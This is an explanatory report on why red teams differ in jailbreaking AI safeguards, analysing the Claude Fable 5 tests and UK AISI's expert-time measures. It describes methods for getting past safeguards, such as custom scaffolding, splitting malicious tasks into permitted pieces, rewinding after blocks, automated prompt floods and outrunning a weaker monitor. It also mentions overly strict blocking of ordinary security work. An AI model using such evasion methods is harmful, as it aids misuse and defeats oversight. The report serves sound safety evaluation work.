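# Why some red teams jailbreak AI models and others fail: skill, access and effort

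## What red teams do and what could explain their different results

A red team is a group of people, or an automated system, that attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses, usually with the developer's permission. Teams that attack nearly the same system often report opposite results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that one outside team got past the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 within a few hours, while participants in a public contest spent roughly a thousand hours on very similar safeguards and found no general way past them.

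*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, notes that the US military used the term "red teaming" as early as the 1960s for modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour, and that computer security uses it for exercises that imitate an adversary. AI red teams today include developers' own staff, contractors, academics, contest participants and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that red teams, unlike a fixed set of test questions, can adapt to the system they are testing. It also warns that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, especially if the team had little access or few resources. Anyone who reads that a red team found no jailbreak therefore needs to know whether the safeguards worked or the testing was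 inadequate.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse: refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, and account controls. A jailbreak is a way of prompting or operating the model that gets past them. Anthropic counts custom software around the model and pipelines in which several models work together as jailbreaks, as well as the cleverly worded messages most people picture.

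In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself on harmful requests until it tends to decline them. Because refusal is learned behaviour, an unusual wording or setting may fail to trigger it. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that screen the input, the output or the main model's internal signals, and they can block a response whatever the main model would have written. For Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic put two classifiers in sequence. A "probe" reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, on all traffic. Whatever the probe flags goes to a specially trained language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. On most interfaces, a flagged request then goes to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester can receive an answer even though the jailbreak failed.

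A developer also chooses how cautious to make a classifier. In a July 2026 post on the same safeguards, Anthropic describes a deliberately wide "safety margin", which means the classifiers block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many harmless ones. Two teams could therefore get different results on the same model if the margin was different when each team tested it.

Testers count universal and task-specific jailbreaks separately because they are not equally dangerous. A task-specific jailbreak works for one request or task, so the attacker has to start again for the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares it to a reusable key. Davies, a researcher at UK AISI, explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that the harmful processes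 that worry the institute take many exchanges with a model, and that a single toxic reply matters much less.

Each organisation sets its own threshold for "universal", so a jailbreak could meet one organisation's standard but not another's. FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one domain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* requires a strong universal jailbreak to achieve accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

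### Measures of success and effort

Red-teaming results are often reported as an attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. The judge may be a person, a language model or a simple text-matching rule. An ASR depends on the harmful requests chosen, the attacker's conditions and the rule for success, so two rates are comparable only if these match.

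Access means what a tester can see and control. It ranges from a chat window (black-box access) to the model's weights, the numbers that define it (white-box access). Between these, testers may be able to use software to send thousands of requests through a programming interface, write the model's standing instructions, rewind a conversation after a block, or use a helpful-only model, which the developer trains without refusals for testing.

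The attempt budget is the number of tries a team makes and the money or computing it uses for them. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker who combined known techniques at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 to find one for Claude Fable 5, if one exists. Raw counts of tries are misleading when comparing people with machines. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that an automated method may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person but still find more breaks, or find them sooner.

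Elicitation effort is all the work that goes into getting the behaviour out of a model, including the attempt budget, time, tools, expertise and adaptation to the defence. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defence under test. Developers use the same idea of effort when they test what a model can do. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists fine-tuning, prompt optimisation, extra tools and setups with several models, and ties the effort to the resources of the attackers in question. UK AISI reduces effort to a single number, the expert time to jailbreak, which is the working hours a skilled team needs to find a jailbreak of a stated kind. Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric", and it is, but it is hard to inflate with easy automated attempts.

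### Six candidate explanations

One team may succeed where another fails because of its skill, its access, the number of attempts it can make, the weakness of the target, the definition of success, or selective reporting. Each of these would produce a different pattern if it were the main cause.

If skill explained most of the difference, the same people would succeed on system after system, while novices with the same hours and access kept failing. Against a fixed target, success would rise with the attacker's ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) reports this pattern, with the capability gap between attacker and target predicting attack success, but its attackers are language models. The pattern is less certain for human attackers. UK AISI's experts needed over seven hours to break one well-defended system, and AISI expects, though it has not measured this, that a novice would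 need far longer.

If access mattered most, a team's results would improve sharply as soon as it got more access, and teams with very different backgrounds would do about equally well with the same access. Open weights are the extreme case, because an attacker who can edit the weights can remove the guardrails outright and needs little jailbreaking skill.

If budget explains the different results, the teams that failed would have succeeded with more attempts. On a plot of success against number of attempts, all teams would lie on roughly one curve, with the unsuccessful ones further to the left, and an amateur with a hundred times as many tries would catch up with the expert.

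If the target's weakness were the main cause of different results, teams would agree about which systems are easy to jailbreak, whatever their methods. Timm and colleagues found a good deal of agreement between two methods. They attacked four models with 1,000 jailbreaks that a program assembled at random and 500 that experts assembled from the same pool of components. The jailbreaks worked on two of the models, and the two methods' success rates rose and fell together across the ten pairings of those models with five domains (a rank correlation of 0.93). But weakness can explain conflicting results on nominally the same system only if it varies within that system. It can vary in this way, since Davies reports that his team needed roughly five hours to jailbreak a model on biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful requests.

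If teams report different results because they define a jailbreak differently, most of the disagreement would disappear if one judge scored all their transcripts under one rule. Different definitions probably explain part of the difference in results on Fable 5, since the quick success was with single questions and the contest required whole tasks.

The remaining explanation is selective reporting, where the published record differs from what teams found. If this were the cause, results would vary with who published them. Davies describes a similar pattern, in which models look very easy to break on social media but very hard to break in some company papers. Results would also conflict less in any exercise that published every participant's outcome.

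Both successful and failed jailbreak attempts can be missing from the public record. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how this happens to successes. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participants must sign agreements not to disclose what they find. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves and have a reputational reason to grade low. Both authors work on jailbreaks and write partly from their own dealings with developers. Failures probably go unrecorded with less notice, because someone who spends a weekend on a model without success has little reason to write it up, though this is inferred from incentives rather than measured.

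### Why a raw comparison of teams cannot separate the causes

In practice, differences in skill, access and budget occur together. Feffer and colleagues surveyed six early exercises and found that a team's resources depended on who was in it. Crowds of volunteers or paid online workers had time limits and reached the models only through programming interfaces. Hand-picked experts had looser limits on time and computing, and sometimes received versions of the model without its guardrails. When such experts outdo a crowd, skill, access or budget could each explain the result equally well.

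A later review, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), examined 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. These included the participants' expertise, the surface they attacked, their incentives and the time they had, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm may share almost none of these properties.

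The same researchers then kept the attacking model and its method the same and changed only the instructions. They wrote 45 versions and ran 100 attacks with each version against each of five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Instructions with examples had higher success rates, and instructions with explicit definitions of harm had lower ones. The attackers were again language models, so the size of the effect may be different for human attackers. Still, the six explanations above don't include the wording of instructions, so the list is probably incomplete.

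Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumed attacker and aim) and the sampling of trials. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

Kaur's framework can also measure how much evidence a failed attack provides. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a given procedure elicits harm from a system of elevated risk, and *q*₀ the probability that it does so from a system of acceptable risk. One failure then provides |log₂[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]| bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. If *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, a failure provides 3.17 bits, which cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nine. If a weak team would succeed 5% of the time against the risky system and 1% of the time against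 the acceptable one, its failure provides only about 0.06 bits. A thousand hours of failed attacks are therefore strong evidence only if the team would probably have broken a weaker system, which can't be determined from the number of hours alone.

The causes of red teams' different results interact, so no one can assign each a fixed share of the credit. In FAR.AI's test, random assembly produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 from 1,000 candidates, and expert assembly produced 385 from 500. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 18 and 231. For Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both methods produced none. Skill therefore appeared to matter enormously against Grok but not at all against Fable. The Fable finding holds only for this set-up, in which the experts wrote their attacks in advance and could not adjust them to the target's replies.

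### Three kinds of skill

"Skill" covers at least three abilities: knowing how models behave, knowing the harmful domain, and building automated tools. A person may have one without the others. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks treats the first two separately. It has one rating for how much a jailbreak offers cybersecurity experts and another for how much expertise with language models someone needs to use it, and a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

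People usually take a talent for jailbreaking to mean knowledge of how models behave, including a sense of which framings a model will accept and what can be learned from a refusal about the safeguard behind it. This knowledge should carry over between domains, so a tester who relies on it would do about as well on chemistry as on computer security if the safeguards were equally strong.

Domain knowledge should not carry over in this way. A biologist knows which questions matter and how a professional would naturally ask them. They can also tell a working answer from a plausible wrong one, which helps with both the attack and its scoring. A team without such an expert may count a reply as a success even if it would be useless to an attacker. UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance does not show that its information is accurate.

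Engineering skill matters more as the targets change from chatbots to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. UK AISI had to adapt its methods substantially before it could test Fable 5 on such tasks. Engineering skill is also the hardest ability to distinguish from a large attempt budget, because it lets a team make more attempts per hour. A team can use it fully only if its access lets software send the requests.

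## Several teams against one system: the Claude Fable 5 tests

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, testers tried to break its cybersecurity safeguards in eight separate efforts. Anthropic ran one itself with an automated attacker. The others were a test by UK AISI, two bounty programmes that paid outsiders for jailbreaks, and tests by three outside vendors and a partner that Anthropic does not name. For most of them, Anthropic reports what the testers attacked, how much work they put in and what they achieved. The team changed from test to test while the target stayed roughly the same, though the differences in the target matter a good deal.

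### What the testers attacked

Most of the testers used the same set of tasks, which Anthropic wrote to resemble real offensive work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, building ransomware or a worm, or compromising a target system. Some tasks took a few tool calls and others a long session. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of its older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if a tester failed, it was probably because of the safeguards and not because the model couldn't do the task.

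The teams' targets varied more than their tasks did. UK AISI, the unnamed partner, the private bounty's participants and Anthropic's own attacker worked on Fable 5 itself. The public bounty and most of the vendors' testing used Claude Opus 4.8 with a copy of Fable's defences. The copy had the same language-model classifier but a separate probe, trained on Opus 4.8. Traffic that the probe clears never reaches the classifier, so differences between the probes could make the copy easier or harder to jailbreak than Fable 5. Anthropic believes the two systems are similar but acknowledges they are not identical.

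Both versions were strict. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that the company tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes the head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who complained that the model refused even to read a blog post about security. A filter this strict will stop many clumsy attacks along with a lot of ordinary work, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the filter can distinguish between them.

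The safeguards blocked every offensive task in Anthropic's tests when nobody tried to evade them, according to SC Media. They also flagged 407 of 410 sessions on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flag came after 27 turns on average.

| Tester | Target | Access and method | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5, launch safeguards | Manual and automated methods, with cybersecurity experts | A few hours, then about two more days | Jailbreak for single questions within hours; later, some steps of agent tasks; no reliable completion of long tasks |
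| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Contest interface; no programming interface (API), no rewinding | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | Contest interface, for verified participants | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Custom software around the model; also a published method | Five days adapting one attack; about five days on the published method | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
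| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Established techniques on one ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | No task completed; uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch safeguards | Single questions, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | Not stated | No harmful request answered |
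| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run, with rewinding and resets | Not stated in hours | 5% of short tasks completed |

### Single questions and whole tasks

UK AISI's red team had a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access. The jailbreak got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team had extended the approach to agent work, where the model uses tools over many turns, and could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. The team could not yet reliably get it to complete long tasks.

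Only completed tasks counted toward the bounties. By that rule, UK AISI had not clearly succeeded by the release date either, which mostly removes the contradiction between its few hours of testing and the contest's thousand hours. Contest participants may well have also got single answers that would not have counted toward a bounty.

This pattern is unsurprising given how Anthropic built the safeguards. It weighted the classifiers' training data towards long agent tasks because it considered these the tasks that enable widespread abuse. A long task also gives the safeguards many more chances to catch an attack than a single question does. When 10a Labs attacked the system, it noticed that the classifiers reacted to more than risky keywords and detected the overall operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together.

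The institute's times may not be comparable with other teams' times. UK AISI warned that they do not measure the relative robustness of Fable 5's safeguards and are not directly comparable with its tests of other models. Its staff had to adapt their methods substantially to long agent tasks, which added hours that a team with its tools ready would not need. They also worked in a compressed testing window, and the test was still running when Anthropic published, so the only finding about complete tasks is that UK AISI needed more than two days and a few hours. Others kept trying after release, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one early claim of success.

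### Ready-made attacks and new ones

UK AISI and the unnamed partner still got different results even though both tested the launch version of the safeguards with single questions. The partner asked about planning cyber attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of these requests, whether or not the partner applied one of 30 publicly available jailbreaks. UK AISI had a working jailbreak within a few hours.

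The most likely reason is that UK AISI developed its attack against the system it was testing, while the partner, judging by Anthropic's description, used existing attacks. A developer can collect public jailbreaks as easily as an attacker can, and Anthropic built its training data to imitate the kinds of jailbreak that worried it most. A score of zero across thirty public jailbreaks therefore mainly shows that the developer had prepared for known attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar split among automated attacks on the released model. Attacks that adjusted to the target did best, and fixed disguises almost never worked.

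This is probably the best evidence for skill in the June tests, since copying a public jailbreak takes almost no skill and devising a new one takes a lot. It isn't conclusive, because each tester wrote its own questions and the two may have graded the answers differently. UK AISI also gave no success rate, so its jailbreak may have worked on only some of its questions. The partner's hours are unknown, so UK AISI may simply have worked longer.

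### What a thousand hours of bounty work consisted of

Gray Swan, a security company that runs red-teaming contests, hosted both bounties. Participants worked in a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They could write the model's standing instructions, send several prompts in one session, and use other companies' models for help, as long as the tested model did the key intellectual work. But they had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both restrictions among its reasons for limited confidence in the results.

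The public contest produced two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks with plausible legitimate uses. Each depended on reworking the particular question or building software around the model for that question.

The thousand hours are Anthropic's estimate of the time spent on about 100,000 attempts. If the estimate is right, each attempt took 36 seconds on average. Most were therefore more likely small variations that the safeguards blocked quickly, and can't have been carefully built attacks on long tasks. Anthropic also doesn't say how many people took part, which affects what the total means. Six experts working for a month would reach a thousand hours, but so would 500 people trying for two hours each. Most of those 500 would spend much of their time learning how the system behaves, and none would have worked on the problem for as long as UK AISI did.

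Participants in the private bounty attacked the real Fable 5, but they made only 2,000 submissions because Anthropic verified the participants and the programme was short. At the public contest's rate of two successes per 100,000 attempts, the expected number of successes from 2,000 submissions is 0.04. The private result therefore can't show whether Fable 5 was harder to break than the Opus 4.8 copy.

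Anthropic continued the private programme as hourly paid work because it was so difficult and the company wanted to keep participants engaged. People who are paid only for success have good reason to leave a hard target for an easier one, especially if they are skilled and have other offers. If that happened here, the bounty lost effort and talent on the hard target, where it needed them most.

### Five days on a published method

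Trajectory Labs was the only outside vendor to complete a demanding task. Its testers put custom software around the model and kept refining their approach until the Opus 4.8 copy exploited a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. Adapting their strategy to the launch version of the safeguards took five days, on top of the time they had spent developing it against an earlier version. They also completed several simpler tasks, using jailbreaks that did not work on other tasks.

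Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The Firefox result fits that expectation, at least for one task at a time. UK AISI's result on single questions conflicts with it unless the expectation covers only whole tasks.

10a Labs spent about 20 hours on its ransomware task and made no progress. Trajectory Labs spent about twice as long just adapting an existing attack to the launch version, assuming one person working eight hours a day. A team as skilled as Trajectory Labs would probably also have failed in 20 hours, so a difference in skill isn't needed to explain the two vendors' different results. ALICE found inconsistent blocking around borderline uses but completed none of the tasks, and Anthropic doesn't report how many hours it spent.

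Trajectory Labs also spent roughly five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method other researchers had published in February 2026. It found no universal jailbreak this way, but it did get some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agent tasks.

There are several possible reasons. The published description may leave out practical knowledge that its inventors have, in which case the obstacle was skill. Anthropic also had about four months to strengthen its safeguards against the public method, so the obstacle may have been the target's defenses. The method may also need more attempts than five days allowed, or work better on single questions than on long tasks.

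The partial success suggests that Anthropic had not closed off the method completely, because the single questions should then have failed as well. The remaining explanations are missing know-how, too few attempts, a poor fit with agent tasks, or a partial fix, and the evidence is not enough to distinguish them. Having the method's inventors spend the same five days on the same safeguards would show how much their experience matters.

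Trajectory Labs, a professional team, had a published description of the attack and a working week, but could not turn it into a universal jailbreak. The team didn't have to invent the attack, but still had to make it work on a new target. Risk estimates that assume anyone can use a published jailbreak from the day it appears are therefore too pessimistic, at least for well-defended systems. It is hard to judge by how much from one team and one method.

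### The same attacker on several models

Anthropic's automated attacker is the only participant with published success rates on more than one model. In each run, the attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, tries to direct the target model through one short cyber task. It has up to 400 turns and can rewind or reset the conversation when the safeguards block it. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, and 5% on Fable 5.

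Since the attacker, its access and its budget stayed the same, the fall from 57% to 5% must come from the target. The attacker's failures are informative because the earlier results show that it can break weaker systems. In Kaur's terms, if it succeeds with probability 0.57 against safeguards like those of Opus 4.8 and 0.05 against safeguards like Fable 5's, one failed task provides about 1.1 bits of evidence that the stronger safeguards are in place, shifting the odds by a factor of 2.2. No similar calculation is possible for 10a Labs or ALICE, because Anthropic gives no result for them on a weaker system under the same conditions. The unnamed partner did compare models, and found Fable 5 the most robust of those it tested, which included Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

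The 5% figure also has limitations. Anthropic repeatedly added attacks from its internal automated red-teamers to the classifiers' training data, and it built this attacker while working to improve the classifiers. Fable 5's safeguards had probably been trained on many similar attacks, so an unfamiliar attacker of equal ability might do better. The tasks were also easy. Some were "as simple as encrypting files on a remote server", Anthropic told SC Media, so it does not regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness.

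The 5% also cannot be compared with the public bounty's two successes in 100,000 attempts, because it is a share of tasks, each tried for up to 400 turns, while the bounty's figure is a share of attempts. If the bounty had reported the share of its tasks that anyone completed, the safeguards would look far less effective.

### The same teams on later safeguards

Two of the vendors tested two later Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, on the same tasks, and Gray Swan joined them with an automated attacker. Opus 5 came out between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The vendors tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, but Anthropic is confident that the results represent the final model. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 results in September 2026.

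| Team | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours; one task completed, with prompting specific to it; no new universal jailbreak strategy | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests; 11 candidate breaks on four tasks, none a complete exploit by Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker; no task completed | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts; no output usable as a weapon |
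| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 150 attempts per task; no task completed | No working exploit in 24 code scenarios; useful answers to 2 of 200 questions |

Trajectory Labs got further than 10a Labs on all three sets of safeguards. One would expect a consistent ranking like this if skill mattered, but on Opus 5 Trajectory Labs also worked about six times as many hours. Fable 5.1 offers a better comparison because the two teams sent almost the same number of requests for the same tasks. Trajectory Labs found 11 candidate breaks, while 10a Labs found none. The number of requests can't explain that difference, but how the teams used each request might. The time spent on each request might also explain it, since 10a Labs' total includes automated prompts that took very little time.

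The result also depends on whether the 11 candidates count as breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that in one case the model had identified and patched a vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the work into requests that the policy allows individually, and Fable 5.1 never saw the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. The 74 hours therefore yielded 11 breaks by the testers' count, four if only working exploits count, and none if Fable 5.1 had to do the whole job.

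Anthropic's reading is reasonable up to a point, since a model that writes harmless components for a stranger has not obviously failed. Its weak point is the claim that less capable models would do about as well unaided, which Anthropic expects but does not report testing for these sessions. If that claim is true, Fable 5.1 added nothing that an attacker lacked; otherwise, the attackers got real help without triggering its safeguards, and Anthropic's count of zero is misleading. Running the weaker model alone on the same four exploits would settle this.

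Anthropic also changed what its safeguards were meant to block. From Opus 5 onwards, it let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. So some of what a tester could have reported as a jailbreak in June was permitted by September. When Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities in its code scenarios, Anthropic did not count this as a safeguard failure.

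Anthropic revised its automated attacker's tasks and grading, reran the test on all three models, and found them comparably robust. Trajectory Labs succeeded on several tasks in June, then on one with Opus 5 and on none that Anthropic accepted with Fable 5.1. That decline may therefore be due as much to chance, hours spent and changed rules as to better safeguards.

The safeguards sections of the two later publications report no attack by UK AISI, the team that had moved fastest in June, although it did test the offensive capabilities of Opus 5. Its absence is partly why the later record looks more uniformly favourable to the safeguards.

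### Successes set limits, failures mostly do not

A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort required, however much the teams differed. UK AISI's result means that experts with its access needed no more than a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer some offensive single questions. Failures by 10a Labs and ALICE, or in 100,000 bounty attempts, do not raise that limit. The most successful tester matters more than the average one for judging the system's safety, because a real attacker needs only one method that works.

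A failure sets no corresponding lower limit, because a better team might have succeeded within hours. Several failures are stronger evidence if the teams tried different things. But the vendors drew partly on the same published techniques and faced the same restrictions, so their failures were not independent.

The June tests hardly show how each team does in other circumstances, which one would need to know to explain why one succeeded and another failed. The eight testers differed in skill, target, access, time, incentives and the rule for success. Several of these changed at once from one tester to the next, so many explanations fit the table equally well. Anthropic also chose the vendors, wrote most of the tasks and judged most of the results. Repeating each test on the older Opus 4.8 safeguards, with the same people and number of hours, would have helped more than adding a ninth team,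 because a failure on Fable 5 is more informative when the team has broken weaker safeguards.

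## One expert team timed across many systems

UK AISI's red team has spent over two years attacking the safeguards of most leading developers. It scores each system by how long experts take to jailbreak it, and its published times range from ten minutes to more than seven hours. The same team ran every test, so differences in general skill can't explain that range, but what the team knew when it began each test might.

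### How the institute uses hours

The team poses as an attacker and works on a system until it finds a jailbreak for a whole category of requests, such as biological misuse. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* mostly gives times for strong universal jailbreaks. These must produce accurate answers, so a jailbreak that makes the model comply but ruins its answers doesn't count.

Systems with similar jailbreak success rates can take very different amounts of time to break. In AISI's best-known comparison, the team found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on two systems released six months apart. This took ten minutes on the older system and over seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. The finished jailbreaks had success rates of 98% and 89%, which alone would suggest that the two systems were about equally weak.

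The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, which goes further than the evidence. AISI doesn't say that the two systems came from the same developer, and it found a tenfold difference between two developers' recent models. Some of the 40-fold difference could therefore be between companies rather than the result of six months of progress.

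### What made a system slow to break

AISI's main comparisons differ in how much they hold constant.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio | What else could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 | Developer, access, the team's methods, whether it knew an attack already |
| Two developers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 | Access, whether the team knew an attack already |
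| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | The requests and the expertise they call for |

The comparison within one model is the most informative because the team and the model were the same. Domain expertise probably doesn't explain the result. The institute's red-teaming work includes biosecurity specialists, whose knowledge should have made the biological safeguards faster to break. The most likely cause is that the developer had protected the model much better against biological misuse than against other harms.

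This also explains some of the contrast Davies sees between company papers and social media posts. Both can be accurate about the same model, and the difference doesn't have to come from skill, because the developer put its effort into a narrow set of requests and the people posting tried others.

The evidence from comparing developers is less certain, but FAR.AI's cost estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* show a similar gap in money instead of hours. AISI also found that an open-weight model took 20 minutes to jailbreak, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

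These comparisons may overlap. AISI doesn't name the models, and the five-hour figure appears in each comparison, so they could all include the same test of one well-defended system.

### Investment and capability

AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort and resources developers put into building, testing and deploying them. A developer may add a monitoring model that checks only for biological misuse, which does not protect other categories. It may also reserve its best safeguards for some of its products. Biology is probably also easier to defend, since AISI notes that developers can block requests more strictly, with less disruption to ordinary users, in categories with fewer benign uses. The 30-fold difference within one model may therefore be partly due to the subject, not just the effort and resources spent on safeguards.

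The main rival explanation, that models become harder to jailbreak as they become more capable, accounts for little of the variation AISI found. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to refuse. AISI took attacks from a public contest it had run with Gray Swan and compared their average success against models from six providers with the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Capability explained just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). More capable models were slightly more robust, but the difference was far smaller than 40-fold.

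The contest data measure how often attacks succeeded, while the 40-fold figure measures hours, so the two effects aren't on the same scale. The analysis also pools models from several providers. If each provider's models became harder to attack as they improved, large differences between providers could hide that trend.

A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its defences don't keep up. AISI gives the example of a model that understands an input its weaker monitoring model cannot. This is a plausible reason why capability alone helps so little, since an attacker on the best-defended systems has to get past both the model and the monitor.

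AISI publishes no figures on what developers spent, so its conclusion about investment is based on what it saw while working with them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) supports that conclusion with an account of one such collaboration. From May to August 2025, the red team attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI strengthened them, and the team attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. The team submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, it needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system.

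The red team's own work was therefore part of the investment. A jailbreak may take a long time partly because the same people found the easier weaknesses in earlier rounds and the developer fixed them. AISI doesn't say whether the seven-hour test followed such rounds.

### Work done before the test began

The 40-fold ratio compares the time taken to find and apply a known attack with the time taken to invent a new one. The team broke the older system in ten minutes using a publicly known vulnerability that someone else had discovered. The newer system required a novel attack, and the seven hours include the time spent inventing it.

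Ten minutes is still a fair measure of how dangerous the older system was, because a real attacker could have used the public attack too. It is a much weaker measure of how well the system would have resisted a new attack. If the developer had patched that one vulnerability the day before, the team might have needed twenty minutes or five hours.

The team can also reuse tools it has already invented, and its score on the next system won't include the time spent developing them. UK AISI's red team developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that Trajectory Labs tried on Fable 5's safeguards. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* puts the method's development at months of work, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. An outside team starting from nothing would have to add those months to its own time.

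The several weeks also help explain why Trajectory Labs got no universal jailbreak from the method in five days. Five days looks too short for most teams even to get the method working, regardless of what Anthropic had done to its safeguards.

Automation also makes the hours harder to interpret. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes four of the institute's experts attacking one chatbot together. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied. AISI doesn't explain whether four people working for an hour counts as one hour or four, or whether the time an algorithm runs unattended counts at all. A team could halve its expert time by buying more computing power, without becoming more skilled.

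### When the clock stops

The score also depends on when the team decides it has succeeded. AISI sets no numerical cut-off for accuracy "close to" that of an unprotected model. If it had required a 95% success rate, the ten-minute jailbreak would still have qualified at 98%, but the seven-hour one would have failed at 89%. The team would have had to continue, which would have raised the ratio above 40 by an unknown amount. Under a very loose rule, the difference could disappear, because AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

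The time needed also depends on how many categories of harmful request a jailbreak must cover. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks as working across a range of categories, but each time in the full report is for a single category. A jailbreak that had to cover every category would take at least as long as one for the best-defended category, so the ten-minute result for non-biological requests would not apply to it.

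The differences could also be due to chance, since AISI reports only one time per system and no range. In a simple model, the team finds working jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate, so the time to the first one follows an exponential distribution. If two systems are equally hard to jailbreak, the probability that a particular one takes at least *r* times as long as the other is 1/(1 + *r*). This is about 2.4% for a ratio of 40 and about 3.2% for the 30-fold difference within one model, so luck is an unlikely explanation for either. For the tenfold difference between developers it is about 9%, so luck is harder to rule out, especially as AISI chose its examples to show how much safeguards vary.

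Real search times probably vary less than this, because experts learn as they go and know some attacks in advance. That would make all three differences harder to attribute to luck. The team can't repeat a test to check, because it would already know an attack that works. A new team of similar ability could repeat the tests, and even two or three repeats would make the published times much easier to interpret.

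### One team's hours and another's

An attacker outside the institute would probably need longer than the published times, because the institute's team had more access as well as more skill. In the 2025 collaboration, OpenAI gave the red team prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitored the conversations, and OpenAI turned off some safeguards so they could attack the others separately. It also turned off account bans. Developing the later universal attacks set off so many warnings that OpenAI expects an ordinary attacker would have been banned before finishing.

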